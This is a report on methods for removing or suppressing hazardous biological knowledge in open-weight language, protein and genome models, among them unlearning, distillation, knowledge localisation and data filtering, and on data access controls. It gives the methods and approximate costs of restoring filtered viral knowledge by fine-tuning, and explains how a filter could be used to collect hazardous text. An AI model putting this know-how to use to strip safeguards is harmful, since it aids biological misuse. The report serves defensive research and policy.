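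A related attempt, which trained Maini and colleagues' models to respond to harmful requests with plausible but useless instructions, also largely failed. More carefully designed documents might work better, but a small developer has little reason to try this now. The developer would have to pay for a language model to rewrite thousands of papers, and the resulting model might do better on the test it was meant to fail.

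### Distilling a cleaned model into a fresh one

In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of an existing "teacher" model. Companies use this to make smaller models that are cheaper to run. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) found that a student can learn to behave like the teacher without acquiring the knowledge that the teacher no longer shows in its outputs.

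They trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another only on English. They then trained the bilingual model until its outputs in both languages were almost identical to those of the English-only model. But when they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster than the English-only model did. A randomly initialized model trained to produce the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The bilingual model's weights had evidently retained some knowledge of Korean that no longer showed in its outputs. Rosati and colleagues made a similar point about filtered models.

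In practice a developer has no English-only model to copy, since making one would require filtering and retraining. Lee and colleagues therefore used ordinary unlearning to suppress the Korean, then distilled the unlearned model into a student that started with random weights. The unlearning needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. The distillation can use unlabelled text, because the student learns to copy the teacher's predictions rather than the words that come next in the text. The student therefore learns little Korean from a Korean page if the teacher no longer predicts Korean well. In some tests, the student resisted relearning almost as well as a model trained on filtered data.

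Starting from random weights is expensive, so the researchers developed a cheaper version called UNDO, which only damages the unlearned model before repairing it:

new weights = (1 − *α*) × unlearned weights + *α* × *β* × random noise

When *α* is 0, nothing changes, and when *α* and *β* are both 1, the student starts from scratch. At *α* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.5 shrinks to 0.2 plus a little noise. The student then learns to imitate the undamaged teacher until it recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the material worth keeping. A higher *α* destroys more of the hidden knowledge, but the repair takes longer.

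At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of perfect filtering with 60% to 80% of the compute of retraining. The saving is probably smaller, because the researchers measured compute in training steps, and each distillation step also needs a forward pass through the teacher. That pass takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, on top of the 6 needed to train the student. Including it raises the range to 80% to 107%, unless the developer stores the teacher's outputs and reuses them. A more certain advantage is that the developer does not have to label the whole training set.

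The evidence for biology is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with *α* = 0.25. UNDO consistently made suppressed WMDP-Bio knowledge harder to restore, but the model lost almost 5 points on MMLU, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers think they trained too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining. More compute might reduce the loss, but nobody knows how much would be enough for a model of useful size.

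### Confining knowledge to weights that can be deleted

Knowledge localisation is meant to cope better than filtering when the developer fails to recognise some of the unwanted text. The developer trains the model on all the text, including unwanted biology, but directs what the model learns from the unwanted text into a reserved set of weights and deletes those weights before release.

*Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the approach. In normal training, every document changes weights throughout the model. Gradient routing multiplies these updates by a mask that depends on the data, so a virology paper might change only the reserved weights. *Beyond Data Filtering* tests an improved version called SGTM, which treats each document according to its label:

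| Label | What happens in training |
|---|---|
| Unwanted | The whole model processes the text, but only the reserved weights change |
| Safe | The software switches off the reserved weights, and the others change |
| None, or uncertain | The model trains normally, and all weights can change |

Training on the safe documents teaches the rest of the model to work without the reserved weights, so deleting those weights does little damage. Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in biology, an unlabelled biology paper tends to change them much more than an unrelated text does. Much of what the model learns from the paper therefore ends up in the weights that the developer will delete.

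The researchers measured this leakage with stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. They left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled text. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it. The leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

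They then trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and used SGTM to remove its knowledge of biology. SGTM removed more of this knowledge than a filter that discarded only biology articles, and more than a stricter filter that also discarded articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Yet it kept more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects than the stricter filter did. However, the model needed 5% to 6% more compute to reach the same general performance.

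The team also counted how much fine-tuning it took for each model to predict biology text as well as an unfiltered model:

| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
| Filter, biology only | 325 | 85 million |
| Filter, biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

These figures are useful for comparing methods on one small model, but not for predicting what an attack on a larger one would require. The researchers expect SGTM, like filtering, to fail against someone who puts the missing information in the prompt.

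*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to models of up to 5 billion parameters. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject. In one experiment, an 800-million-parameter model had separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The developer can switch off any combination of these modules after a single training run.

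GRAM performed about as well as filtering when every document was labelled correctly, and better when the researchers labelled only half the training data. They scored each method by the fraction of its training that an ordinary model would need to predict the removed subjects as well as the treated model does, so a lower score means better removal. With half the data labelled, GRAM scored 0.60 and filtering 0.85. A score of 0 is not expected, because general knowledge of English already helps a model predict a virology paper.

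Roland and colleagues report that GRAM gives a fivefold saving over filtering, because it produces five versions of a model in one run, where filtering would need five runs. This would not help most open-weight developers, since a developer that publishes one version needs only one filtered run. GRAM would make more sense for a university that wanted to publish a model without virology and keep the complete version for vetted colleagues. Even that university would have a simpler option, which is to train a model on filtered data and then add a separate adapter for each subject. The researchers got similar results this way, provided that all the data had labels and only one adapter was in use.

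Their test of tamper resistance was also mild, using about half a million tokens of fine-tuning data, roughly 1/600 of the number O'Brien and colleagues used. They expect a larger attack to recover part of the knowledge, and they do not know whether later instruction training would weaken the separation between modules. For now, the case for localisation is that it tolerates labelling errors. Maiwald and colleagues still describe strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard developed so far.

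### What each method requires of a developer

The methods that a small developer can most easily apply are the ones that attackers can most easily undo:

| Method | Public code | Compute | Who could apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training | Yes | A short fine-tuning run | Anyone who can fine-tune the model |
| TAR | Yes | Many times more than ordinary fine-tuning | Developers who can fine-tune and have experienced staff |
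| Distillation with UNDO | Yes | From a small fraction of pretraining to about the cost of retraining | Developers who pretrain, or who distil models anyway |
| Knowledge localisation with SGTM | Yes | A full pretraining run plus 5% to 6% | Developers who pretrain from scratch |

Almost anyone can afford circuit breaking. At the speed of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, one processor could train a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens in less than half an hour, including the extra passes through the frozen copy. The developer also needs suitable text on the unwanted topic, such as the WMDP-Bio papers.

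TAR takes longer because every training step contains a simulated attack. Kuo and colleagues trained it for 750 steps, each with 4 to 16 simulated attack steps, for a total of 3,000 to 12,000 simulated steps. A small company could afford this much training. Choosing the settings is harder, because poor ones can ruin the model's general ability.

For a model like O'Brien and colleagues', which cost about $62,000 to train, UNDO at full strength would cost roughly $50,000 to $66,000, including the cost of running the teacher model. That expense is hard to justify for a company that only wants to adapt an existing model, but a company that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one can run an unlearning method on the teacher first and pay little extra. A group that continues pretraining someone else's model might be able to do something similar during its planned training, though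 Lee and colleagues did not test this.

Knowledge localisation doesn't help a developer that starts from a finished model, because biological knowledge is already spread through its weights. But *Beyond Data Filtering* mentions a 2025 method by Schoepf and colleagues that moves unwanted knowledge into newly added neurons after training. This method would suit more small developers if it proved hard to reverse.

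A developer that relies on circuit breaking should apply it after all other training, since later fine-tuning would probably remove it. The developer can use the public TamperBench toolkit, which includes tests with harmless fine-tuning as well as deliberate attacks, to find out how easily customers could remove circuit breaking by accident.

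## Does filtering protect open protein and genome models?

Leaving viral sequences out of a biological model's training data makes the model worse at viruses and hardly affects anything else, but someone who has the weights can cheaply restore the lost performance. Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein models in a study that the UK AI Security Institute published in October 2026. Even for their largest model, restoring performance took at most about $80 of computing time.

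### How biological models differ from language models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, with a different letter for each of the 20 common kinds. A protein model such as ESM-2 trains on millions of these strings, learning to predict hidden letters from the rest. A genome model such as Evo 2 learns to predict the next letter of a DNA sequence from the letters before it. Researchers use such models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a protein or designing new sequences.

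These models are usually small. *Phage evolutionary relationships emerge from protein language model-based proteome representation* describes running the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2 on a single graphics card. Small teams can also build good ones. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, reports that three MIT graduate students took four months to build Boltz-1, an open model that predicts protein structures as accurately as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3. The paper also cites a count that found developers had run biosecurity tests for fewer than 2.5% of biological model releases.

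Filtering protein and genome data is easier than filtering text. Each entry in a sequence database names the organism it came from, so a developer can remove viruses by their labels, without a keyword list or classifier.

### What ESM3-open and Evo 2 left out

Two well-known open models had filtered training data. One is ESM3-open, a protein model, whose developers removed sequences unique to viruses and any from the US government's list of regulated pathogens and toxins. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) report in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* that the developers also removed the model's ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins.

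Evo 2's developers trained it on about 9 trillion letters of DNA, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*. They left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, to avoid spreading the ability to design viruses that cause human disease. They kept bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria.

Filtering made both models worse on viruses. But nobody had trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, and the developers' tests did not show how the effect changes with model size or how hard it is to reverse.

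### How the ESM-2 experiment worked

Maiwald and colleagues trained 23 models from scratch with the ESM-2 architecture, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They used about 49.5 million protein sequences from a public database and four filters, each of which removed everything the narrower ones did:

| What the filter removed | Sequences | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |
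| Virus families that infect any eukaryote | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| All viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| All viruses, and other proteins that resemble viral ones | 2,363,337 | 4.8% |

At 3 billion parameters, the study included only an unfiltered model and models trained with the two widest filters. Every model processed about 315 billion tokens, each a single amino acid. By the usual formula, training each of the largest models took 5.7 × 10²¹ operations, which would cost about $19,000 at the processor speed and price the study assumes.

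The team tested the models on three tasks. In the simplest, the model guesses a hidden amino acid from the rest of the protein. If *p* is the probability that the model gives to the right answer, its error is:

loss = average of −ln *p*

The widest filter raised the 650-million-parameter model's loss on viral proteins by 0.161. Since e^−0.161 is about 0.85, the filtered model typically gave the right amino acid a probability about 15% lower than the unfiltered model did, for example 17% instead of 20%. On non-viral proteins, the loss changed by at most 0.008 at any model size, which changes the probability by less than 1%.

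The second task is to rank mutations by their effect on a protein. The model scores each mutation by how much less probability it assigns to the new amino acid than to the original. The researchers used rank correlation to compare these rankings with laboratory measurements from 217 experiments, 31 of them on viral proteins. The correlation is 1 if the two orders match and 0 if they are unrelated.

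Filtering lowered the average correlation on viral proteins by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and by 0.124 at 3 billion. The change was not statistically significant in the smaller models. On non-viral proteins, models trained with and without filtering improved equally as model size increased.

In the third task, the researchers used the model's attention weights to predict which distant parts of a protein chain touch when it folds. At 3 billion parameters, precision fell by 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and rose by 0.6 points on non-viral proteins.

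The effect of filtering grows with model size because unfiltered models improve more on viruses as they get larger than filtered models do. Between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, models trained without viruses improved only 36% as much at ranking viral mutations as unfiltered models did. The gap was still widening when the team stopped training, after less than a third of the steps used for the original ESM-2. However, the team trained each model only once, so some of the differences between sizes could be due to chance.

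### Most of the loss is in one virus family

The averages don't show how much the results varied between viruses. Among families with enough test sequences to measure, Retroviridae, the family that includes HIV, accounted for about 77.5% of the largest model's performance loss in the guessing task. This is partly because retroviruses supplied 926 of the 1,461 test sequences from human-infecting viruses. The unfiltered model also performed better on this family than on any other, so its performance there had further to fall.

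The mutation task shows the same pattern. These are the results for the largest model after the removal of all viruses:

| Family | Experiments | Change in correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Retroviridae | 6 | −0.342 |
| Flaviviridae (dengue, Zika) | 3 | −0.294 |
| Orthomyxoviridae (influenza) | 9 | −0.018 |
| Siphoviridae (bacteriophages) | 5 | −0.010 |

Retroviruses are the only group for which the researchers can be confident that performance fell. The change for Flaviviridae is nearly as large, but it is based on three experiments, which are too few to rule out chance. The average fall across all 31 experiments is 0.124, but about 0.07 without the six on retroviruses.

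A developer who reported only the average would therefore mislead readers about the filter's effect on influenza, which is a much more obvious pandemic threat. The filter may have failed there because ESM-2, which is weaker on viral proteins than some other protein models, would have learned little about influenza anyway. The same filter might have more effect on a model that would otherwise be good at modeling influenza proteins.

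Removing some families also had little effect on the model's performance on others. This makes filtering precise, but a developer who wants to limit a model's ability on a particular family has to remove that family. The narrowest filter accounted for most of the effect. At 650 million parameters, removing 42 times as many sequences as that filter did increased the loss on viral proteins only 1.6 times.

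### What it costs to put the viruses back

Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral sequences they had removed. They counted a model as recovered once it did as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. They checked only at intervals, so each cost is a range:

| Parameters | Guessing amino acids | Ranking mutations |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 | Under $0.50 |
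| 650 million | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 |

The middle column covers bacteriophages and unclassified viruses, which took longest to recover at 650 million parameters. At that size, the most worrying viruses were among the cheapest to recover, at about $4 to $6 for viruses on official biosecurity control lists and at most $2 for influenza A.

The highest figure, $79, is about 0.4% of the cost of pretraining the model. It is close to the $50 estimate for a fine-tuning attack on O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language model, but here fine-tuning fully restored performance on viruses on average. The fine-tuned models still did worse than the unfiltered model on a few individual experiments. Fine-tuning also made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but this loss was less than a tenth of the improvement on viruses and would matter little to an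 attacker.

Recovery costs more for larger models because filtering leaves them with a wider gap to close. Maiwald and colleagues think this could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, but models would have to grow a great deal first. For a model with 30 billion parameters, recovery would cost about $800 if the cost rose in proportion to size, or roughly $4,000 if it kept rising as steeply as it did between 150 million and 650 million parameters.

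A laboratory could also weaken the filter's effect unintentionally. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model. On viral experiments unrelated to the training data, fine-tuning closed 33% of the gap. The recovery was only partial, since the unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues' language models regained no proxy knowledge when fine-tuned on unrelated text.

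### Why missing data is a weaker barrier here

O'Brien and colleagues hoped that people attacking a filtered language model would struggle to find suitable text. There is less reason to expect this difficulty with protein and genome models, because the sequences a developer removes usually come from the same public databases as the ones it keeps. An attacker can easily find the removed sequences using the same labels the developer used to filter them out. For this reason, Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of collecting data out of their estimates, though they caution that other kinds of biological data may be harder to get.

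Lack of skill is becoming less of a barrier too. In March 2026 Kamile Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to fine-tune Evo 2 on human-infecting viruses. It took a weekend and about $760, and the agent never refused. The model improved on the viruses it was trained on, but its improvement on other viruses was not statistically significant. Righetti and colleagues consider the risk low because other public models are already better at such tasks. They also acknowledge that Lukosiute had published training code to work from.

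Lukosiute was repeating an experiment by Black and colleagues, who had fine-tuned Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses and tested it on 12 others. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely letters the model is choosing between. DNA has four letters, so guessing gives a perplexity of 4. Evo 2's perplexity on the unseen viruses was 3.83 before fine-tuning, hardly better than guessing, and 3.55 after. A version fine-tuned on bacteriophages reached 3.73, and the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant.

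A second test measured how well the models identified mutations that help the Covid-19 virus evade antibodies. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the filtered original did no better than chance, the fine-tuned model scored 0.59, and a specialised tool scored 0.8. This is evidence that fine-tuning can restore some of what filtering removes, but the restored ability was weak.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that filtering's protection depends on how closely the viruses used for fine-tuning are related to the target virus. After less than one processor-hour of fine-tuning on related species, Evo 2 predicted the sequences of an unseen species about as well as harmless DNA from its original training. Predicting viruses from a different, more distantly related genus was much harder, and in one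 of two virus families, long fine-tuning produced no significant improvement.

Wei and colleagues raised Evo 2's correlation on viral mutations from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the score of the unfiltered ESM-2. This took about 29 processor-hours, which would cost $115 at $4 an hour. They got almost the same result, 0.159, without changing the weights, by fitting a simple statistical model to Evo 2's internal activations. They conclude that Evo 2 had learned something about viral mutations despite the filter. But the same procedure gave about 0.10 with Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model, so much of the score probably came from the laboratory data used in the fitting. The researchers call the correlations modest and say that the model is not readily exploitable for harm.

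### Restricting access to the most sensitive data

If filtering fails because anyone can get the missing data, one response is to control the data. More than 100 researchers endorsed the general idea of data controls after a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose a detailed scheme with five Biosecurity Data Levels:

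| Level | Kind of data | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Most biological data | Open |
| 1 | General data on viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as sequences | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | Data on how certain animal viruses behave, such as which species they infect | Users prove their identity |
| 3 | Data on how human viruses behave, such as how well they spread | Approval for each use |
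| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than the natural virus | Screening in advance |

At the two highest levels, researchers would send their code to the data in a secure computing environment, and only checked results could leave. The weights of models trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay inside, so developers could not publish those models as open-weight models.

An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules, which would apply to companies as well as scientists with government grants. Researchers would get guaranteed deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues included the deadlines and appeals because committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for genetic data. Bloomfield and colleagues also want Congress to pay for a shared platform, since a small laboratory could not afford to build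 its own.

The scheme could help open-weight developers, because publishing a filtered model would be less worrying if attackers could not get the data they needed for fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues' results give this some support, since their models had to train on a virus family to become good at it. But the scheme covers only newly created data, so it would not raise the $80 cost of recovery in their experiment, which used sequences already public.

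The benefit of filtering depends on whether dangerous abilities require new laboratory measurements of how viruses behave. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that such measurements matter most, but point out that some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. Their proposed data levels would need revision if models can learn enough that way. Righetti and colleagues think data may be a strong bottleneck, though they expect AI agents to get better at assembling datasets from results scattered through published papers.

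*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises the objection that such controls could delay work on a pandemic. Scientists shared the first genome of the Covid-19 virus on 10 January 2020, and within weeks laboratories were studying how it enters human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to design vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of this work might have fallen under level 3 or 4.

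Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions during a significant outbreak, but in January 2020 a panel would have had to make that decision before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. This objection, raised by someone who otherwise supports the proposal, is a good reason to make the exception fast and automatic. The proposal also faces a political obstacle. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) notes that the White House's Genesis Mission is meant to speed up research by training AI on massive scientific datasets.

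### What an academic group can claim after filtering

A group that filters its training data knows which sequences it removed, but it needs an unfiltered model for comparison to find out which abilities the filtered model lost. At the study's prices, pretraining a second 650-million-parameter model would cost about $4,000. A smaller model would be cheaper but might not show the effect, since filtering reduced performance on the mutation task only at 650 million parameters and above.

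The group should report results for each virus family, because a fall in the average may come almost entirely from retroviruses. Even a family's average might understate the danger of a model that usually fails but occasionally produces something viable, because, as Black and colleagues point out, someone seeking to cause harm can tolerate more failures than a vaccine developer can. They call for tests designed to rule out particular harms, but the field does not yet have any such tests.

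The group cannot claim that the filter will withstand fine-tuning by someone with the removed sequences and a small budget. It also cannot assume that filtering lowers the overall risk, because the original ESM-2 is public and includes viral proteins. Other groups deliberately train models on viruses. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* describes one such model, LucaVirus, as a tool for virology and public health. A filter is more useful when the new model would otherwise be better at modeling viruses than anything already available.

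In that case, a group might prefer to keep the weights and let only approved users run the model. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes tiers of access based on a tool's risk, with checks on who the users are and whether their purpose is legitimate. The group could then monitor use and withdraw access, but the model would not be open-weight. A small team can also sometimes build an open equivalent within months, as happened with Boltz-1.

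## Which filters and filtered models are public, and what do companies keep private?

EleutherAI has published most of what a developer would need to repeat its filtering study, including the finished models, but not the cleaned training text. Companies that filter training data for safety have disclosed much less. OpenAI and Moonshot have announced that they filtered their data, but have said little about how a small developer could do the same.

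### What EleutherAI released

The models are the easiest part to obtain. O'Brien and colleagues released 18, each with 6.9 billion parameters. They include the unfiltered baseline, models trained with different combinations of filters, versions with circuit breaking and the two models trained on false biology. According to the baseline's model card, EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, most come with checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals during training), which researchers can use to see when a model learns a piece of knowledge.

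EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance Model Suite* also includes checkpoints with optimizer states, the running totals that training software uses to decide how far to move each weight. Another group could use them to continue training from where EleutherAI stopped. The suite's Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use and modification.

The other parts of the release vary in how easy they are to get:

| Part | Status |
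|---|---|
| Filtering code, test code and training settings | Public |
| 18 models | Public |
| Original training text (410 million documents for the main phase, 89 million for annealing) | Public, unfiltered |
| Rebuilt versions of WMDP-Bio | Public |
| Instructions given to Llama for choosing keywords and labelling text | Printed in the paper |
| Keyword list (6,178 terms) | Paper prints a random sample of 100; not in the Hugging Face collection |
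| Trained classifier | Paper gives its settings; not in the Hugging Face collection |
| Labelled proxy papers from WMDP | Available on registration |
| Cleaned training text | Withheld |
| Removed documents | Withheld, apart from a small sample |

The keyword list and the classifier matter most to a developer who wants to filter its own text. A developer who cannot find them in EleutherAI's code repository would have to rebuild them from the labelled papers and the published instructions. O'Brien and colleagues report that building the filter took about 70% of their filtering compute, and running it on all the training text took the other 30%. Most of the compute for building it went to having Llama label and rewrite documents. A finished list and classifier would therefore save the next developer most of the compute, as well as the staff time.

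EleutherAI released the models for research, and they would make a poor basis for a product. It states in the model card that they are not intended for deployment and warns that they often repeat themselves, do not follow instructions and work only in English. Hugging Face counted 225 downloads of the unfiltered model in a month, compared with over 3 million for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Researchers seem to be the main users.

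### Choosing among the released models

The model card includes results for a filter that the paper describes but does not score. This "extra-weak" filter uses the classifier in both phases of training, with the higher threshold of 0.5. It removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of the annealing documents.

| Model | WMDP-Bio, robust multiple-choice | WMDP-Bio, cloze | MMLU | HellaSwag |
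|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 55.8% |
| Extra-weak filter | 38.0% | 29.4% | 44.1% | 55.3% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.9% |
| Strong filter and circuit breaking | 25.0% | 26.1% | 39.5% | 48.0% |
| Strong filter, circuit breaking and latent adversarial training | 27.8% | 24.0% | 42.1% | 56.2% |

The extra-weak filter removed only a ninth as many pretraining documents as the strong filter but achieved about 60% of its reduction in proxy knowledge. That is attractive for a developer who wants to keep as much medicine and harmless virology as possible. But the model trained with this filter was not among the 11 in O'Brien and colleagues' main tests, so its resistance to fine-tuning is unknown. It was probably also trained on more of the proxy text than the other filtered models, which could make the missing knowledge easier to restore.

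Adding circuit breaking to the strong filter reduced the WMDP-Bio multiple-choice score to chance, but it also lowered MMLU by almost 4 points and HellaSwag by almost 8. The version with latent adversarial training kept most of its general ability. A developer who chose a model only by its WMDP-Bio score could easily pick the one that lost more general ability.

### Why nobody can download the cleaned text

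A cleaned copy of a standard web corpus would be the most convenient thing to share, because any developer could train on it without running a filter. O'Brien and colleagues write that "in an abundance of caution" they did not release their "dataset of filtered pretraining data". The phrase could mean the text that the filter kept or the documents that it removed. In practice they released neither, since their Hugging Face collection lists only two training sets, both labeled unfiltered.

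Keeping the removed documents private would achieve little if the cleaned text were public, because anyone could identify them by comparing the cleaned text with the original. The strong filter kept about 375 million of the 410 million documents in the main phase, so the comparison would reveal the other roughly 35 million. EleutherAI could not have prevented this by withholding the original, because it came from a web corpus that the company Zyphra had already released publicly.

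The precaution probably prevents little harm in this case. Most of what the keyword list removes is harmless, and anyone looking for this sort of material would find far more use in the WMDP collection's 24,453 proxy papers, which anyone can apply for. It would be more valuable for a filter that targeted more dangerous text and made fewer mistakes.

However, it means that every developer who wants the cleaned text has to filter the same 410 million documents again. Two developers who use slightly different keyword lists will also end up with different training data, which makes their models harder to compare.

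### A filter can also find what it removes

A program that recognises hazardous text can also help someone collect it, because they could run the same software a developer uses for filtering and keep the high-scoring documents instead of discarding them.

A made-up example shows how much help this could be. Suppose one web page in 1,000 contains hazardous material, and a filter flags 98% of those pages along with 5% of harmless ones. In a million pages, it would flag:

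hazardous pages: 0.98 × 1,000 = 980

harmless pages: 0.05 × 999,000 = 49,950

The filter works well for a developer because it misses only 20 of the hazardous pages and discards 5% of the harmless ones. It also helps a collector, since about one flagged page in 52 is hazardous, compared with one in 1,000 before filtering. The collector still has a lot to read, but about a nineteenth as much for each hazardous page found.

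A developer wants the filter to miss as little hazardous text as possible and can accept many false alarms, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they chose their low threshold. A collector can miss most of the hazardous pages as long as the ones they find are relevant, so a keyword list with many false alarms serves them poorly. A classifier that scores each document works better, because the collector can raise the threshold until few harmless pages remain.

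There are two reasons not to exaggerate the danger. First, general-purpose language models can already sort documents by topic. In Anthropic's filtering study, a model with written instructions recognised harmful documents slightly better than a small purpose-built classifier, so withholding the small classifier makes sorting more expensive but does not prevent it. Second, EleutherAI trained its filter to recognise biothreat proxy knowledge, so the filter is best at finding the harmless material that surrounds dangerous knowledge.

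The second reason also limits what developers can share, because the filters that preserve the most biomedical knowledge may be the least suitable to publish. A filter trained on truly hazardous examples might leave more ordinary medicine and virology in the training data, since it would not need to remove everything on related topics. But its creators would have more reason to keep the filter and those examples private.

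WMDP's creators faced the same problem with their test. *The WMDP Benchmark*, from the Center for AI Safety, one of the non-profits behind the test, explains that the team left questions out of the public set if expert reviewers identified them as especially hazardous. The team also took legal advice on complying with US export controls. According to O'Brien and colleagues, WMDP's creators have not shared the keyword list they used to separate general biology papers from risky ones, or revealed which paper each question came from.

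### Open, gated or hosted

Fully open sharing is easiest for a small user. For example, littlelearner-ll's *LittleCurriculum Filter*, which selects text suitable for young schoolchildren, provides its word lists and two trained classifiers, and a user can download everything and filter a file with a handful of commands. The larger classifier is a 299-megabyte file based on ModernBERT, the same family of models that O'Brien and colleagues used. A biosecurity filter would be technically easy to distribute in this form, but it would carry hazards that a filter for children's text does not. Its creators could not withdraw it if it turned out to be more hazardous than they had thought, and they would have to accept that people collecting hazardous text could download it too.

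The WMDP proxy papers are an example of gated access. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that helped create the test, asks applicants for their name, email address and affiliations, and the names and affiliations of everyone who may have access to the papers. Academic researchers must also name their principal investigator. People with no affiliation can write "N/A". SecureBio tells applicants to get in touch if they have not received the data within 24 hours, which suggests the checks are light.

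A company with five employees can easily fill in this form, but the restriction on sharing is more of a problem. Applicants have to agree not to share the papers with anyone outside their list of collaborators without permission. A developer can use the papers to build a filter but cannot include them in its own open release, so everyone who wants to check or improve the filter has to apply separately. It is also unclear whether the restriction would affect a classifier trained on the papers, so a cautious developer would ask before publishing one.

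Hosted access gives the provider the most control, because the filter stays on the provider's servers and users send it text to check. Biology platforms already work in a similar way. Scientists can apply through Biohub's *Request for Research Access* to use restricted keywords or sequences on its platform, and reviews may take up to 30 days. That wait could be expensive for a small developer that has already rented processors for a training run.

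A hosted text filter would also reveal what it finds. A user who submits a public web corpus would get back a list of documents to delete, which is also an index to the material the provider wanted to protect. Returning only yes or no instead of scores would make the index less precise. The provider could also log requests, limit their number and verify users' identities. But a developer has to check its whole corpus, which for 500 billion tokens is roughly 2 terabytes of text, so a limit low enough to hinder someone collecting the protected material could also make the service useless for pretraining.

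Sharing a filtered model avoids much of this problem. The model does not reveal which documents the filter removed, and a developer who downloads it needs neither the classifier nor the labelled papers. It is also the only one of these options that helps developers who just fine-tune, since a filter is of no use after pretraining. But the developer has to accept the model's size, languages and gaps in knowledge.

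Hosting can also make up for some of those gaps. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give only trusted users access to a database of dual-use biology. The filtered model would look up facts there that it didn't learn in training. They propose this for models behind a company's interface, but a vaccine laboratory could do something similar with a filtered open-weight model and a restricted database. The laboratory would benefit from the model's ability to use information in its prompt, which attackers can also exploit. The Center for AI Safety similarly proposes letting approved virologists and security professionals use an unrestricted model through a controlled interface.

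### Other public models with less hazardous knowledge

A few other public models have had some hazardous knowledge removed or suppressed. The Center for AI Safety's *WMDP Benchmark* collection includes three language models, with 7, 34 and 47 billion parameters, treated with an unlearning method called RMU. The largest has almost seven times as many parameters as EleutherAI's models, and all three were already trained to chat, so they are closer to something a company might use. But *Beyond Data Filtering* found in a small-scale comparison that fine-tuning reverses RMU much faster than it reverses filtering.

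The filtered biological models ESM3-open and Evo 2 are also public. Unlike them, EleutherAI's release includes a matching unfiltered model, which Rosati and colleagues needed to test whether filtering had made the weights harder to modify.

### gpt-oss was tested for what it could do, not for what the filter did

OpenAI has reported filtering gpt-oss's training data for safety, and other large companies have reported doing the same for some of their models. O'Brien and colleagues cite documents from Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, but found that none gave precise details of what the company had filtered, how it had filtered it, how much it had removed or how it had judged the result. They make the same criticism of gpt-oss specifically.

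OpenAI disclosed more about the finished model's abilities. In its worst-case study, it trained one version of gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats, letting it browse the web during training, and another version for hacking competitions. Both did worse than the closed model o3. Compared with other open-weight models of the time, gpt-oss might have increased biological capabilities slightly but did not substantially advance them. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

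OpenAI's study is a demanding test because it let the fine-tuned model use the web. Fine-tuning combined with retrieval defeated every safeguard that O'Brien and colleagues tried. A developer that tested its model without web access would learn much less about what an attacker could do.

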